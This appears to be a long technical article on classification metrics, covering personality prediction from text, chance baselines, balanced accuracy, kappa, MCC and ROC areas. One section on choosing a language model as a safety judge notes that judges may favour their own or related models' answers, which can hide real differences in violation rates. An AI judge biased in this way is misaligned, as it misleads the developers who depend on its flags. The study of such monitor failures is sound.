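Papers that used the same measure often defined different classification tasks. Some split the scores at the median, some at the mean and others elsewhere. Some made three classes, and some left out people with middling scores.

Novikov and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell whether a precision of 0.3 or an accuracy of 0.7 is trivial without knowing the share of people in each class. A classifier with no skill would reach a precision of 0.3 if 30% of people were in the positive class, and an accuracy of 0.7 if 70% were in the larger class.

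They also found that papers reporting F1 often left out which class was positive or how they had averaged the classes. In the MyPersonality sample of 250 Facebook users, for instance, predicting the positive class for everyone gives an F1 of 0.83 for openness if "high" is the positive class and 0.46 if "low" is.

### Converting the results to correlations

To compare the papers, Novikov and colleagues estimated what correlation between predicted and true scores would produce each reported result. They assumed that the two sets of scores were jointly normal and proceeded in three steps:

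1. For every correlation from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they simulated 10 million pairs of true and predicted scores.
2. They split the simulated scores into classes and calculated accuracy, F1 and the other measures for each correlation.
3. For each published result, they looked up the closest simulated value and took the correlation that had produced it.

A published accuracy of 63%, for example, corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 if the classes are equal. The arcsine formula gives the same answer for accuracy with equal classes without a simulation, but simulating lets the same procedure also cover F1, unequal classes and tests that leave out the middle scores.

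Using the method requires knowing where the cuts are. Novikov and colleagues always placed the label cut and the prediction cut at the same point, which assumes that each model predicted "high" for exactly as many people as were labeled "high". For the Big Five, they also assumed equal classes, although they thought some imbalance was likely. For the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into types of very different sizes, they instead used the published class shares and dropped two studies that gave none.

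Ten of the converted correlations for the Big Five were negative, as if the models predicted the opposite of the trait. The lowest was −0.43, for neuroticism in MyPersonality. Novikov and colleagues suggest that the classes in such studies may have been very unequal.

That explanation works for F1 but not for accuracy. About 40% of the MyPersonality users are in the high class for neuroticism, so guessing "high" for a random 40% of them gives an expected F1 of 0.40. If the classes were equal, guessing "high" for a random half would give 0.50. The conversion therefore treats 0.40 as worse than chance and turns it into a correlation of −0.32. However, guessing in proportion to unequal classes gives an expected accuracy above 50%, so the correlation converted from accuracy is too high.

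Unequal classes also can't explain every negative value. Rahman and colleagues' 2019 results for extraversion in the Essays dataset converted to −0.33, even though the two classes are almost the same size. The assumption about the cuts is a more likely cause. If the original figure was an F1 score, a model with no skill could have produced it by labeling only about 31% of the writers extraverted.

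Inflated correlations are harder to notice than negative ones. The reviewed papers reused the same MyPersonality sample more than any other dataset, in almost 30 cases. Always answering "high" for openness is right for 70.4% of its users, and the conversion would turn that accuracy into a correlation of 0.60.

### How well the models predicted personality

Novikov and colleagues excluded most of the papers before comparing results. Only 44, about a fifth, reported using separate data to train a model, choose its settings and test it. They then excluded 16 that reported only error measures the method could not convert, and four more for other reasons, leaving 24.

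In these studies, the highest credible correlations between predictions and people's own questionnaire scores were 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. At an even split, this corresponds to 64% to 66% accuracy. Two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9 on the same trait, which corresponds to 70% to 86%. Novikov and colleagues concluded that the predictions could not simply replace questionnaire scores.

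A few studies reported higher correlations. One reported correlations above 0.6 for all five traits, and another reported about 0.75 for neuroticism. In both, the researchers may have used the test data when they prepared the models' inputs, so Novikov and colleagues did not count these results towards the credible maximum.

Models did better when the labels came from strangers who had judged each person than when they came from the person's own scores. In one study of people's favourite pictures on the photo site Flickr, the model's predictions correlated at 0.22 to 0.28 with people's own scores and 0.54 to 0.70 with strangers' ratings, probably because the strangers had seen the same pictures as the model. At an even split, the accuracy would be 57–59% for people's own scores and 68–75% for strangers' ratings, so a reader also needs to know whose judgement the labels record.

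### Another meaning of "accuracy"

Some of these papers use "accuracy" to mean how close predicted scores are to true scores, rather than how often a classification is correct. A 2016 competition asked teams to predict how viewers had rated the personality of people in 10,000 short video clips. The organisers scored the teams by "mean accuracy", which they defined as one minus a relative version of the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true scores. Later papers often used one minus the plain mean absolute error. Novikov and colleagues found that at least one review had mistaken mean accuracy for the share of correct classifications.

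The chance level of this measure is very high, because most scores lie close to the mean. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Predicting the mean for everyone is then wrong by 0.12 on average, which gives an "accuracy" of 88%. Better predictions add little:

| Correlation between prediction and score | One minus mean absolute error | Accuracy at a median split |
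|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean for everyone) | 88.0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 94.8% | 86% |

A reader who mistook 89.6% for the share of correct classifications would think the model nearly perfect. How good 89.6% is also depends on the spread of the scores. If their standard deviation were 0.10, predicting the mean for everyone would reach 92%.

### Five language models and a threshold of 0.5

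In 2025, Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the Big Five personality traits without any training on the task. They gave texts from Essays, MyPersonality and Pandora to GPT-4 and four small open models, and asked whether each trait was present or absent. They used a short prompt with every model, and also tested the open models with a longer prompt that described the trait. That made 135 experiments, one for each combination of model, prompt, dataset and trait.

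To find results with at least some information in them, they kept only experiments with an accuracy of 0.5 or more, then those that also reached 0.5 on F1, and finally those with an F1 of at least 0.5 for both "present" and "absent". Only 13 experiments met the last condition. They acknowledge that 0.5 is not the true chance level when classes are unequal. The actual chance levels in their data vary widely across the five traits:

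| Dataset | Majority baseline | F1 of always answering "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.0–53.1% | 0.67–0.69 |
| MyPersonality | 52.0–70.4% | 0.55–0.83 |
| Pandora | 54.8–82.3% | 0.30–0.62 |

A classifier that always names the larger class passes the accuracy threshold for every trait in every dataset. One that always answers "present" reaches an F1 of 0.5 for "present" on all traits in Essays and MyPersonality and on two of the five in Pandora.

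The final condition is much better. Without skill, both expected F1 scores can reach 0.5 only if the classes are exactly equal and the guesser answers "present" half the time. But many of the classes in Essays and MyPersonality are almost equal, so the expected scores from a coin toss are close enough to 0.5 that a little luck is enough to pass.

The 13 experiments therefore differ a good deal in how far they beat the majority baseline:

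| Model | Trait and dataset | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Agreeableness, MyPersonality | 60.8% | 53.6% | +7.2 |
| GPT-4 | Agreeableness, Essays | 59.3% | 53.1% | +6.2 |
| Mistral | Openness, Essays | 58.4% | 51.5% | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Agreeableness, MyPersonality | 56.8% | 53.6% | +3.2 |
| Phi-3 | Conscientiousness, Essays | 55.9% | 50.8% | +5.1 |
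| Mistral | Agreeableness, Essays | 55.6% | 53.1% | +2.5 |
| Phi-3 | Agreeableness, Essays | 54.5% | 53.1% | +1.4 |
| Phi-3 | Agreeableness, MyPersonality | 54.2% | 53.8% | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Conscientiousness, MyPersonality | 52.4% | 52.0% | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Agreeableness, Essays | 52.3% | 53.1% | −0.8 |
| Gemma | Openness, Essays | 51.8% | 51.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 | Openness, Pandora | 51.0% | 54.8% | −3.8 |
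| Phi-3 | Neuroticism, MyPersonality | 50.4% | 60.4% | −10.0 |

Three of the 13 are below the majority baseline. These models may still have some skill, but very little. For openness in Pandora, GPT-4 answered "present" for 57% of the texts with the label and 54% of those without it.

Di Cursi and colleagues consider only one result balanced, Mistral's for agreeableness in MyPersonality, where the model correctly classified about 60% of each class. Its accuracy of 60.8% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.33 if the classes were split evenly. This result was also the best of the 13 and came from only 250 people, so luck may have contributed.

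The first two filters were too weak, as the most accurate experiment that passed them shows. In that experiment, Llama 3.1 was right about openness for 63.2% of the MyPersonality users, with an F1 of 0.76 for "present". Always answering "present" would have given an accuracy of 70.4% and an F1 of 0.83. Llama answered "present" for 82% of the users who had the label and 82% of those who did not, so its answers were unrelated to the labels. It scored well only because it usually named the larger class.

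Di Cursi and colleagues also compared the precision of "present" and "absent" answers, and found that the gap mostly followed the class shares, as one would expect from models with little skill. The longer prompts made the open models answer "present" more often, which raised recall for that class and lowered it for the other. When most people have the trait, this shift can raise accuracy without improving skill.

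The baseline can also change when a model refuses to answer or gives an unusable reply, because the researchers left those texts out of the scoring. With the short prompt, Phi-3 gave no valid answer about conscientiousness for 84% of the essays. Of the remaining 399, 54.9% were in the high class, compared with 50.8% of all essays. Phi-3's accuracy of 52.6% is above the majority baseline for the whole dataset but below the baseline for the essays it was scored on.

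### Newer studies and their measures

Four of the five models in these experiments were small, and the fifth, GPT-4, dates from 2023. Most studies since then have predicted numerical scores and reported correlations or errors, which can be interpreted without knowing the share of people in each class. In an early example, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred scores from people's Facebook updates. The average correlation between the inferred scores and the users' own was 0.29, which corresponds to 59% accuracy when the classes are equal.

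Average error, like accuracy, needs a baseline. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked GPT-4 and three small open models to fill in a 60-question personality test as if they were a particular Facebook user. When given the user's posts and asked one question at a time, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 for openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Gemma had one of 0.49. Without any posts, Gemma and Llama had an error of 0.47. All of these errors were lower than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population, so beating that baseline doesn't show that a model learned anything from the posts.

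The models could do this because the users were alike. Half of them scored 4.25 or more for openness, so a high estimate for every user was often nearly right. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest.

Di Cursi and colleagues use the random draw as their main baseline, although always predicting the population average is harder to beat. When scores are normally distributed, the expected error of a random draw is 1.41 times that of predicting the average. They left out correlations, arguing that these can look weak when scores vary little, even if the errors are small. But a correlation would have shown whether a model predicted higher scores for the users who actually had them, which the average error does not show.

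In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave interviews with 518 people to four models, including GPT-5 mini and a version of DeepSeek, and sorted the predicted scores into low, moderate and high. "Off-by-one accuracy", which also counts a neighbouring class as correct, was above 70% for most traits, and a Llama model reached 100% on three traits. But no model's predicted scores had a correlation above 0.27 with the self-reported scores. Answering "moderate" for everyone always gives 100% off-by-one accuracy, and the Llama model had moved towards moderate answers.

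Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, kept the high and low classes but made them nearly equal in size. From the MyPersonality users, they selected the largest group in which, for each trait, between 45% and 55% of people were high. This left 164 people and a majority baseline of at most 55%. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a single status update per person, with two different prompts. Only 4 of the 50 resulting associations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

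Longer texts gave clearer results. On 2,468 essays, the correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's labels and the true ones ranged from 0.115 for neuroticism to 0.220 for conscientiousness. Harbison and Goel also report Cohen's kappa. Because the classes are almost equal in size, a reader can use kappa to calculate the accuracy, which was about 61% for conscientiousness and 52% for neuroticism. The correlation and kappa for neuroticism together imply that the model gave the same answer for about 96% of the essays, so its prediction cut was far from the median.

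Other researchers report better results. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score personality from people's recorded thoughts and video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks do, such as ratings by people who know the person. Averaging the models' scores worked best. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study included just over 160 people and did not collect ratings from their friends or family, so the comparison with such ratings relies on other research.

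Models trained on people's scores have exceeded the correlation limit of 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues found in 2021. *FACET* (2026) describes a model that estimates traits from interviews about people's lives. The model explained up to 32.8% of the variance, with the highest figure for openness. That figure requires a correlation of at least 0.57, which corresponds to an accuracy of at least 69% at an even split.

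*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, again using the 518 interviews. With a prompt alone, GPT-5 mini's correlations were between −0.09 and 0.16. After training on four fifths of the interviews, GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest, but its correlation for openness was slightly negative. A correlation of 0.72 corresponds to about 76% accuracy at an even split.

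The 0.72 comes from one test set of about 104 people, and it may partly reflect how the researchers assembled the data. The participants came from five studies of different groups (firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured people, students and other adults), and the interview questions differed between studies. If the groups also differed in their average scores, a model could predict conscientiousness fairly well just by detecting whether the speaker was a firefighter or a student.

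Two details fit this explanation. The conscientiousness scores had a standard deviation of 1.30, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 in a typical large internet sample. The very short questionnaire could account for some of that difference. A simpler model also did better on conscientiousness after training on 82 people than on all 414, which might happen if it only had to tell the groups apart. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's untuned settings may partly explain this result. Calculating the correlation separately within each of the five groups would show how much of it comes from differences between individuals.

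## Do measures with a fixed chance level solve the problem?

The chance levels of accuracy and F1 change with the class balance, so a reader needs a new baseline for every dataset. On some other measures, every no-skill classifier has the same expected score at any class balance, either 0 or 0.5 depending on the measure. A score above that value is a sign of skill if the test set is large enough. The size of the score is harder to interpret, because some of these measures still change with the class balance for a classifier with skill, and the others don't measure how often a positive prediction is right.

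### What the measures have in common

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J is their sum minus one, so balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2 and the two always rank classifiers in the same order. A no-skill rule that labels a share q of all cases positive has expected sensitivity q and expected specificity 1 − q. These add to 1, so the rule's expected J is 0 and its expected balanced accuracy is 0.5 for every q and every class balance.

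Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with that of a guesser who answers "positive" as often as the classifier does:

kappa = (accuracy − guesser's accuracy) / (1 − guesser's accuracy)

A kappa of 0.3 means the classifier's accuracy is 30% of the way from that guesser's accuracy to 100%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

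J, kappa and MCC all start from the same comparison. In the example with 100 cases, the classifier was right about 18 of its 36 positive predictions, and a guesser who picked 36 cases at random would be right about 10.8 on average. The excess is 7.2 cases, or 0.072 of all cases. With E for this share,

J = E / [π(1 − π)]

kappa = 2E / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

MCC = E / √[π(1 − π) × q(1 − q)]

The expected value of E is 0 for a rule with no skill, so the three measures are 0 as well. However, if a rule always gives the same answer, its MCC is 0 divided by 0, which Baygin and colleagues leave undefined.

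The table applies these measures to three classifiers from earlier sections:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Balanced accuracy | J | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 cases | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 96.6% | 98.2% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 on openness in MyPersonality | 63.2% | 70.4% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

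Accuracy and its baseline don't separate Llama, which showed no skill, from the other two. Any of the four other measures does.

The area under the ROC curve uses a score for each case instead of a yes-or-no label. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) as the cutoff for a positive prediction is lowered, which raises both rates from 0 to 1. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case, with ties counting one half. Scores unrelated to the true classes give an expected area of 0.5. If a model outputs only labels, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy.

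A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way. The area under it, which software often calculates as "average precision", has no fixed chance level. The chance level is close to the prevalence, and a little higher in small samples.

Even when a measure has a fixed chance level, a single score can be high by luck. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each class balance from 99:1 to 1:99. The mean ROC area stayed near 0.5, but at some balances the runs above 0.5 averaged about 0.75. A test set with a single positive case would produce that figure, because random predictions are equally likely to rank that case anywhere.

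MCC varied much less in these runs, but that doesn't make it more reliable. If 1% of cases are positive and a classifier labels half of all cases positive, MCC is only a fifth of J, so the effect of skill shrinks as much as the effect of luck.

### A constant baseline and its price

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, listed properties that a good measure should have and checked which measures have them. Three of these properties conflict:

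- Constant baseline: random labels have the same expected score for any number of cases and any sizes of the true and predicted classes, as long as the guesser uses both classes.
- Monotonicity: correcting one wrong prediction always raises the score.
- Distance: a linear rescaling turns the measure into a distance between two sets of labels. The distance is the same in both directions, it is 0 only if the sets are identical, and a detour through a third set is never shorter than the direct route.

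| Measure, for two classes | Constant baseline | Monotonicity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no | yes | yes |
| F1 | no | yes | no |
| Balanced accuracy, J | yes | yes | no |
| Kappa | yes | yes | no |
| MCC | yes | yes | no |

The distance property is useful when the labels are imperfect. Suppose the labels match the truth in 95% of cases and a model matches those labels in 80%. Because the share of disagreements is a distance, the model's accuracy against the truth must lie between 75% and 85%. Measures without this property don't guarantee such bounds.

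Gösgens and colleagues proved that no measure for two classes can have all three properties. An example with ten cases, one of them positive, shows why. Let d₁ be the distance from the truth when a classifier misses the positive and raises one false alarm, d₂ the distance when it misses the positive and raises two false alarms, and h the distance when it finds the positive and raises one false alarm.

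A guesser who labels one random case positive is exactly right one time in ten and otherwise at distance d₁. A guesser who labels two random cases positive includes the right one two times in ten, at distance h, and is otherwise at distance d₂. A constant baseline makes their average distances equal:

9d₁ = 2h + 8d₂

Two sets of labels that each mark a different single case as positive are d₁ apart. Each is at distance h from the set that marks both cases, so the triangle inequality requires d₁ ≤ 2h. Substituting this into the equation gives 9d₁ ≥ d₁ + 8d₂, so d₁ ≥ d₂. An extra false alarm would then not move the predictions further from the truth, which violates monotonicity.

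Gösgens and colleagues suggest giving up the distance property unless an application needs it. Under some smoothness assumptions, they show that every measure with all their other properties equals the excess E times a factor that depends only on the sizes of the true and predicted classes. MCC is one such measure. Another is "symmetric balanced accuracy", which for two classes is the average of sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of negative predictions that are correct. Ordinary balanced accuracy isn't in this group because swapping the true and predicted labels changes its value.

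Measures with a fixed chance level can still disagree about which of two classifiers is better. Gösgens and colleagues compared six cutoffs for a rain forecasting model at Yandex's weather service. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked pairs of cutoffs differently 96.5% of the time, since accuracy was higher for strict cutoffs and balanced accuracy for lenient ones. Balanced accuracy and MCC disagreed 52% of the time, although both have a fixed chance level. MCC and F1 disagreed only 3.4% of the time, although F1 has no fixed chance level.

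### A fixed chance level is not a fixed value

People often call a measure "robust to imbalance" without saying which of two things they mean. One is that guessing has the same expected score whatever the class proportions. The other is that a classifier that does better than guessing keeps the same score when the class proportions change, as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

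| Measure | Same chance level for every no-skill rule and class balance | Same value at every prevalence for fixed sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision, F1 | no | no, except accuracy when the two rates are equal |
| Recall | no, equals the share labelled positive | yes |
| Kappa, MCC | yes | no |
| Balanced accuracy, J | yes | yes |
| Precision-recall area | no | no |
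| ROC area | yes | yes |

For the two areas, the second column assumes that the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

The classifier that Baygin and colleagues used to show how precision falls with prevalence, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, has these scores on the other measures. The values at 1% come from the formulas and the rest from their tutorial:

| Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
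|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
| 10% | 0.850 | 0.534 | 0.559 |
| 1% | 0.850 | 0.121 | 0.225 |
| 0.1% | 0.850 | 0.014 | 0.074 |

This classifier finds 80% of the positives and wrongly flags only 10% of the negatives, yet its MCC is 0.074, close to the chance level of 0. The MCC is low because only 0.1% of cases are positive but about 10% are labelled positive, so nearly all the positive predictions are wrong.

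MCC can rise even when a classifier gets worse in both classes, if the class balance also changes. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80 on a test set with 90% positives, but 0.80 and 0.75 on a test set with 60% positives. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.825 to 0.775, but MCC rises from 0.47 to 0.55. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, constructed a case of this kind to warn chemists who test their models on datasets with different class balances. They also point out that balanced accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have at a prevalence of 50%.

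The areas under the two curves differ in a similar way. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the ROC area was 0.866 at both 50% and 1% positives, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The chance level for average precision fell proportionally much more, from 0.51 to 0.01, so average precision was less than twice chance at 50% positives but over 30 times chance at 1%.

### Moving the label cut

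Balanced accuracy stays constant if the mix of cases changes and the classes themselves do not. A researcher who moves the cut on a bell-shaped score also changes what "high" means, so sensitivity and specificity change too. The table uses the earlier predictor with a correlation of 0.5, with the label cut and the prediction cut always at the same percentile:

| Class balance | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
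|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| 60/40 | 67.8% | 0.665 |
| 70/30 | 71.4% | 0.660 |
| 80/20 | 77.4% | 0.647 |
| 90/10 | 86.5% | 0.625 |

Balanced accuracy falls by only 4 points, while accuracy rises and its margin over the majority baseline disappears. Balanced accuracy is therefore a much better guide to the strength of a prediction when researchers split the data near the middle. Kappa and MCC do equally well here, because both equal J when a model labels as many cases positive as there are positive cases.

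This stability depends on the prediction cut. If the cut is chosen to maximise accuracy, the same predictor's balanced accuracy is 0.61 at a 70/30 split but about 0.51 at 90/10, because it then labels almost nobody "high". Ahmad and Mehmood's enzyme model had this problem for hydrolases, with a balanced accuracy of only about 0.55 at the default cut despite a ROC area of 0.64.

The ROC area does not depend on the prediction cutoff, but it is on a different scale from accuracy. For jointly normal scores and a median split, the area equals 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2). At r = 0.5, the same predictor has an ROC area of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.67.

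### Choosing a language model as a judge

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge labels each answer, for example as breaking a safety rule or not, and the developers compare the models by the share of answers it flags. To choose a judge, they test several on a "golden set" of answers with trusted labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should pick the judge with the highest balanced accuracy.

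Their main argument follows from one equation. If a share v of a model's answers really break the rule, the judge flags

flagged share = sensitivity × v + (1 − specificity) × (1 − v)

When v rises by one point, the rate the judge reports rises by J points, where J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The reported difference between two models is therefore J times the true difference. If J is 0.61, a true gap of 5 points appears as about 3 points.

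The paper compares two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 83 broke a rule. A third column shows the result of never flagging anything:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 | undefined |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.917 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
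| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 | undefined |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, while judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that never flags anything is more accurate than either.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy rank the two judges differently because they weight missed violations and false alarms differently. Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, which is four for each extra violation. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so B scores higher. Balanced accuracy gives each class the same total weight. There are 11 acceptable answers for every violation, so one missed violation counts as much as 11 false alarms, and A scores higher. A is the better choice only if a missed violation does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, so a developer who considers it three times as bad should prefer B.

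Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Each judge rated five models whose violation rates were between 1% and 50%, and the best judge was the one that ranked the most pairs of models correctly. They then checked how often each measure, calculated on a separate golden set, picked that judge:

| Measure | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
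|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when violations were rare in the golden set, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled.

The simulation supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and F1, but it drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1. Half of the judges were therefore worse than guessing, and few developers would consider such judges. The simulation also left out MCC and kappa, and there are strong arguments that MCC is the right measure for this task.

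That claim depends on chance variation, because developers see only a limited number of answers. A difference between models' flagged shares is easy to detect if it is large compared with the random variation in those shares. A higher J makes the difference larger, but flagging more answers usually makes the variation larger too. For models with similar violation rates, the ratio of difference to variation is proportional to the judge's MCC at that prevalence. By this measure, judges A and B are almost equally good at detecting small differences between models with violation rates near 8.3%.

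In the paper's other example, balanced accuracy and MCC rank two judges differently. At 20% prevalence, the first judge has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and a stricter one has a recall of 0.20 and a specificity of 1.00. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is 0.61 rather than 0.60. But if two models have true violation rates of 17.5% and 22.5%, and each judge reads 2,000 answers from each model, the stricter judge would rank the models correctly about 95% of the time and the first judge about 92%. The stricter judge also has the higher MCC, 0.41 against 0.35.

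With very large samples, chance variation matters less than bias. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes a judge has the same error rates for every model it assesses, although language models may favour their own answers or those of related models. Suppose judge A compares a model with 5% violations and one with 10%. If the judge's false positive rate were only about 3 points higher for the safer model, its results would show no difference between them. A measure that averages over all the models could not detect this bias.

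### Precision in the population of interest

Balanced accuracy describes how a classifier does in each class, but people who use it meet the classes in their real proportions. Someone who reviews flagged answers needs to know how many of them really break a rule. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show how to calculate this for any prevalence:

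precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The table applies the formula to the two judges and to a hypothetical classifier from the same paper, which finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags one negative in a thousand:

| | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 50% | Precision at 8.3% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.81 | 84% | 32% | 5% |
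| Judge B | 0.75 | 88% | 41% | 7% |
| Brabec and colleagues' classifier | 0.80 | over 99% | 98% | 86% |

Judge A and the hypothetical classifier have almost the same balanced accuracy. But if 1% of answers broke a rule, 19 of every 20 answers flagged by judge A would be acceptable, compared with about one in seven for the other classifier. When events are rare, a small change in specificity can change precision far more than it changes balanced accuracy.

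Brabec and colleagues also warn that which of two classifiers scores higher on F1 or precision-recall area can depend on prevalence. In the judges example, judge B has the higher F1 at 8.3% prevalence, but judge A would lead by 0.80 to 0.69 with equal classes. A researcher could choose a class balance that favours a particular model. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting F1 or precision over a range of prevalences instead of reporting a single value.

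Some researchers discard cases from a test set until its prevalence matches the real one. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it leaves fewer cases for estimating the two error rates. It is better to keep all the cases and put the estimated rates into the formula.

Even then, the result can be very uncertain. With 10,000 negatives, the hypothetical classifier would raise about 10 false alarms, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 7 false alarms would give a precision of 46%, and 13 would give 32%.

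The ROC area has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. Brabec and colleagues point out that much of it can come from cutoffs with too many false alarms to be usable, and they suggest the precision-recall area instead for rare events. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common belief that the precision-recall area is generally better for comparing models when classes are unequal. They show that the precision-recall area can unduly reward improvements for groups in which positives are more common, which can widen disparities between groups.

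### The dispute between MCC and balanced accuracy

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because accuracy and F1 can be inflated when classes are unequal. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) extends the argument to balanced accuracy and J.

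The argument for MCC over balanced accuracy is based on four rates: sensitivity, specificity, precision and the share of negative predictions that are correct. A high MCC guarantees that all four are high, whereas a high balanced accuracy guarantees only three, because either the positive or the negative predictions can still be mostly wrong. MCC combines J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) with "markedness" (precision plus the share of negative predictions that are correct, minus one). When both are positive, MCC is the square root of their product, so it is low if either is close to 0.

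In one example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels 90,000 of 100,000 positives and 9 of 10 negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90 and its MCC is 0.03. They call the balanced accuracy misleading because only about one in a thousand of the classifier's negative predictions is right. The balanced accuracy also depends heavily on the ten negatives, and one more error among them would lower it by 5 points.

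Chicco and colleagues view the reverse case more favourably. A test finds 100 of 101 sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its J is 0.94, but its MCC is 0.14 because only 2% of the people it flags are sick. They accept that the test may still be useful for deciding who needs further tests, since anyone it clears is almost certainly healthy.

The paper concedes that the MCCs of classifiers from different datasets should not be compared. In one of its examples, a classifier tested on equal classes has true positive and true negative rates of 0.70, and a better one, tested on data with 5% positives, has rates of 0.80. The better classifier has the lower MCC, 0.3 compared with 0.4.

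Chicco and colleagues also write that only J and balanced accuracy measure how far a classifier is from guessing. They imagine a student who copies half of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guesses the rest. If f is the share copied and q is the rate of guessing "yes", sensitivity is f + (1 − f)q and specificity is f + (1 − f)(1 − q). J therefore equals f, regardless of q or the proportion of correct answers that are "yes". MCC generally differs from f unless the student answers "yes" as often as "yes" is the correct answer.

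Their title therefore claims more than their argument supports. MCC better summarizes how well labels and predictions match in one population, while J better measures how well a classifier tells the classes apart. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, blurs this difference. It calls MCC robust to class imbalance and warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, but MCC depends on prevalence too.

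Guesné and colleagues propose a compromise, a "balanced MCC" recalculated for equal classes. It equals J / √[1 − (sensitivity − specificity)²], so it is the same as J when sensitivity and specificity are equal. Balanced MCC can be compared across datasets, but it loses the connection to a real population that Chicco and colleagues value in MCC.

The choice of measure may matter less for picking a model than the dispute suggests. *SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) tested a version of MCC that uses a model's probabilities instead of its labels. Across 18 settings with unequal classes, models selected with this version had no overall advantage in test MCC over those selected with established measures, including the ROC area and average precision.

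### Rare events and faulty labels

The differences between these measures become extreme when events are rare. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated forecasts of events with probabilities from one in a hundred down to one in a million. For a model of moderate strength, the prediction cutoff with the highest F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer, and the cutoff with the highest MCC moved almost identically. A system whose cutoff was chosen by either measure would therefore hardly ever raise an alarm.

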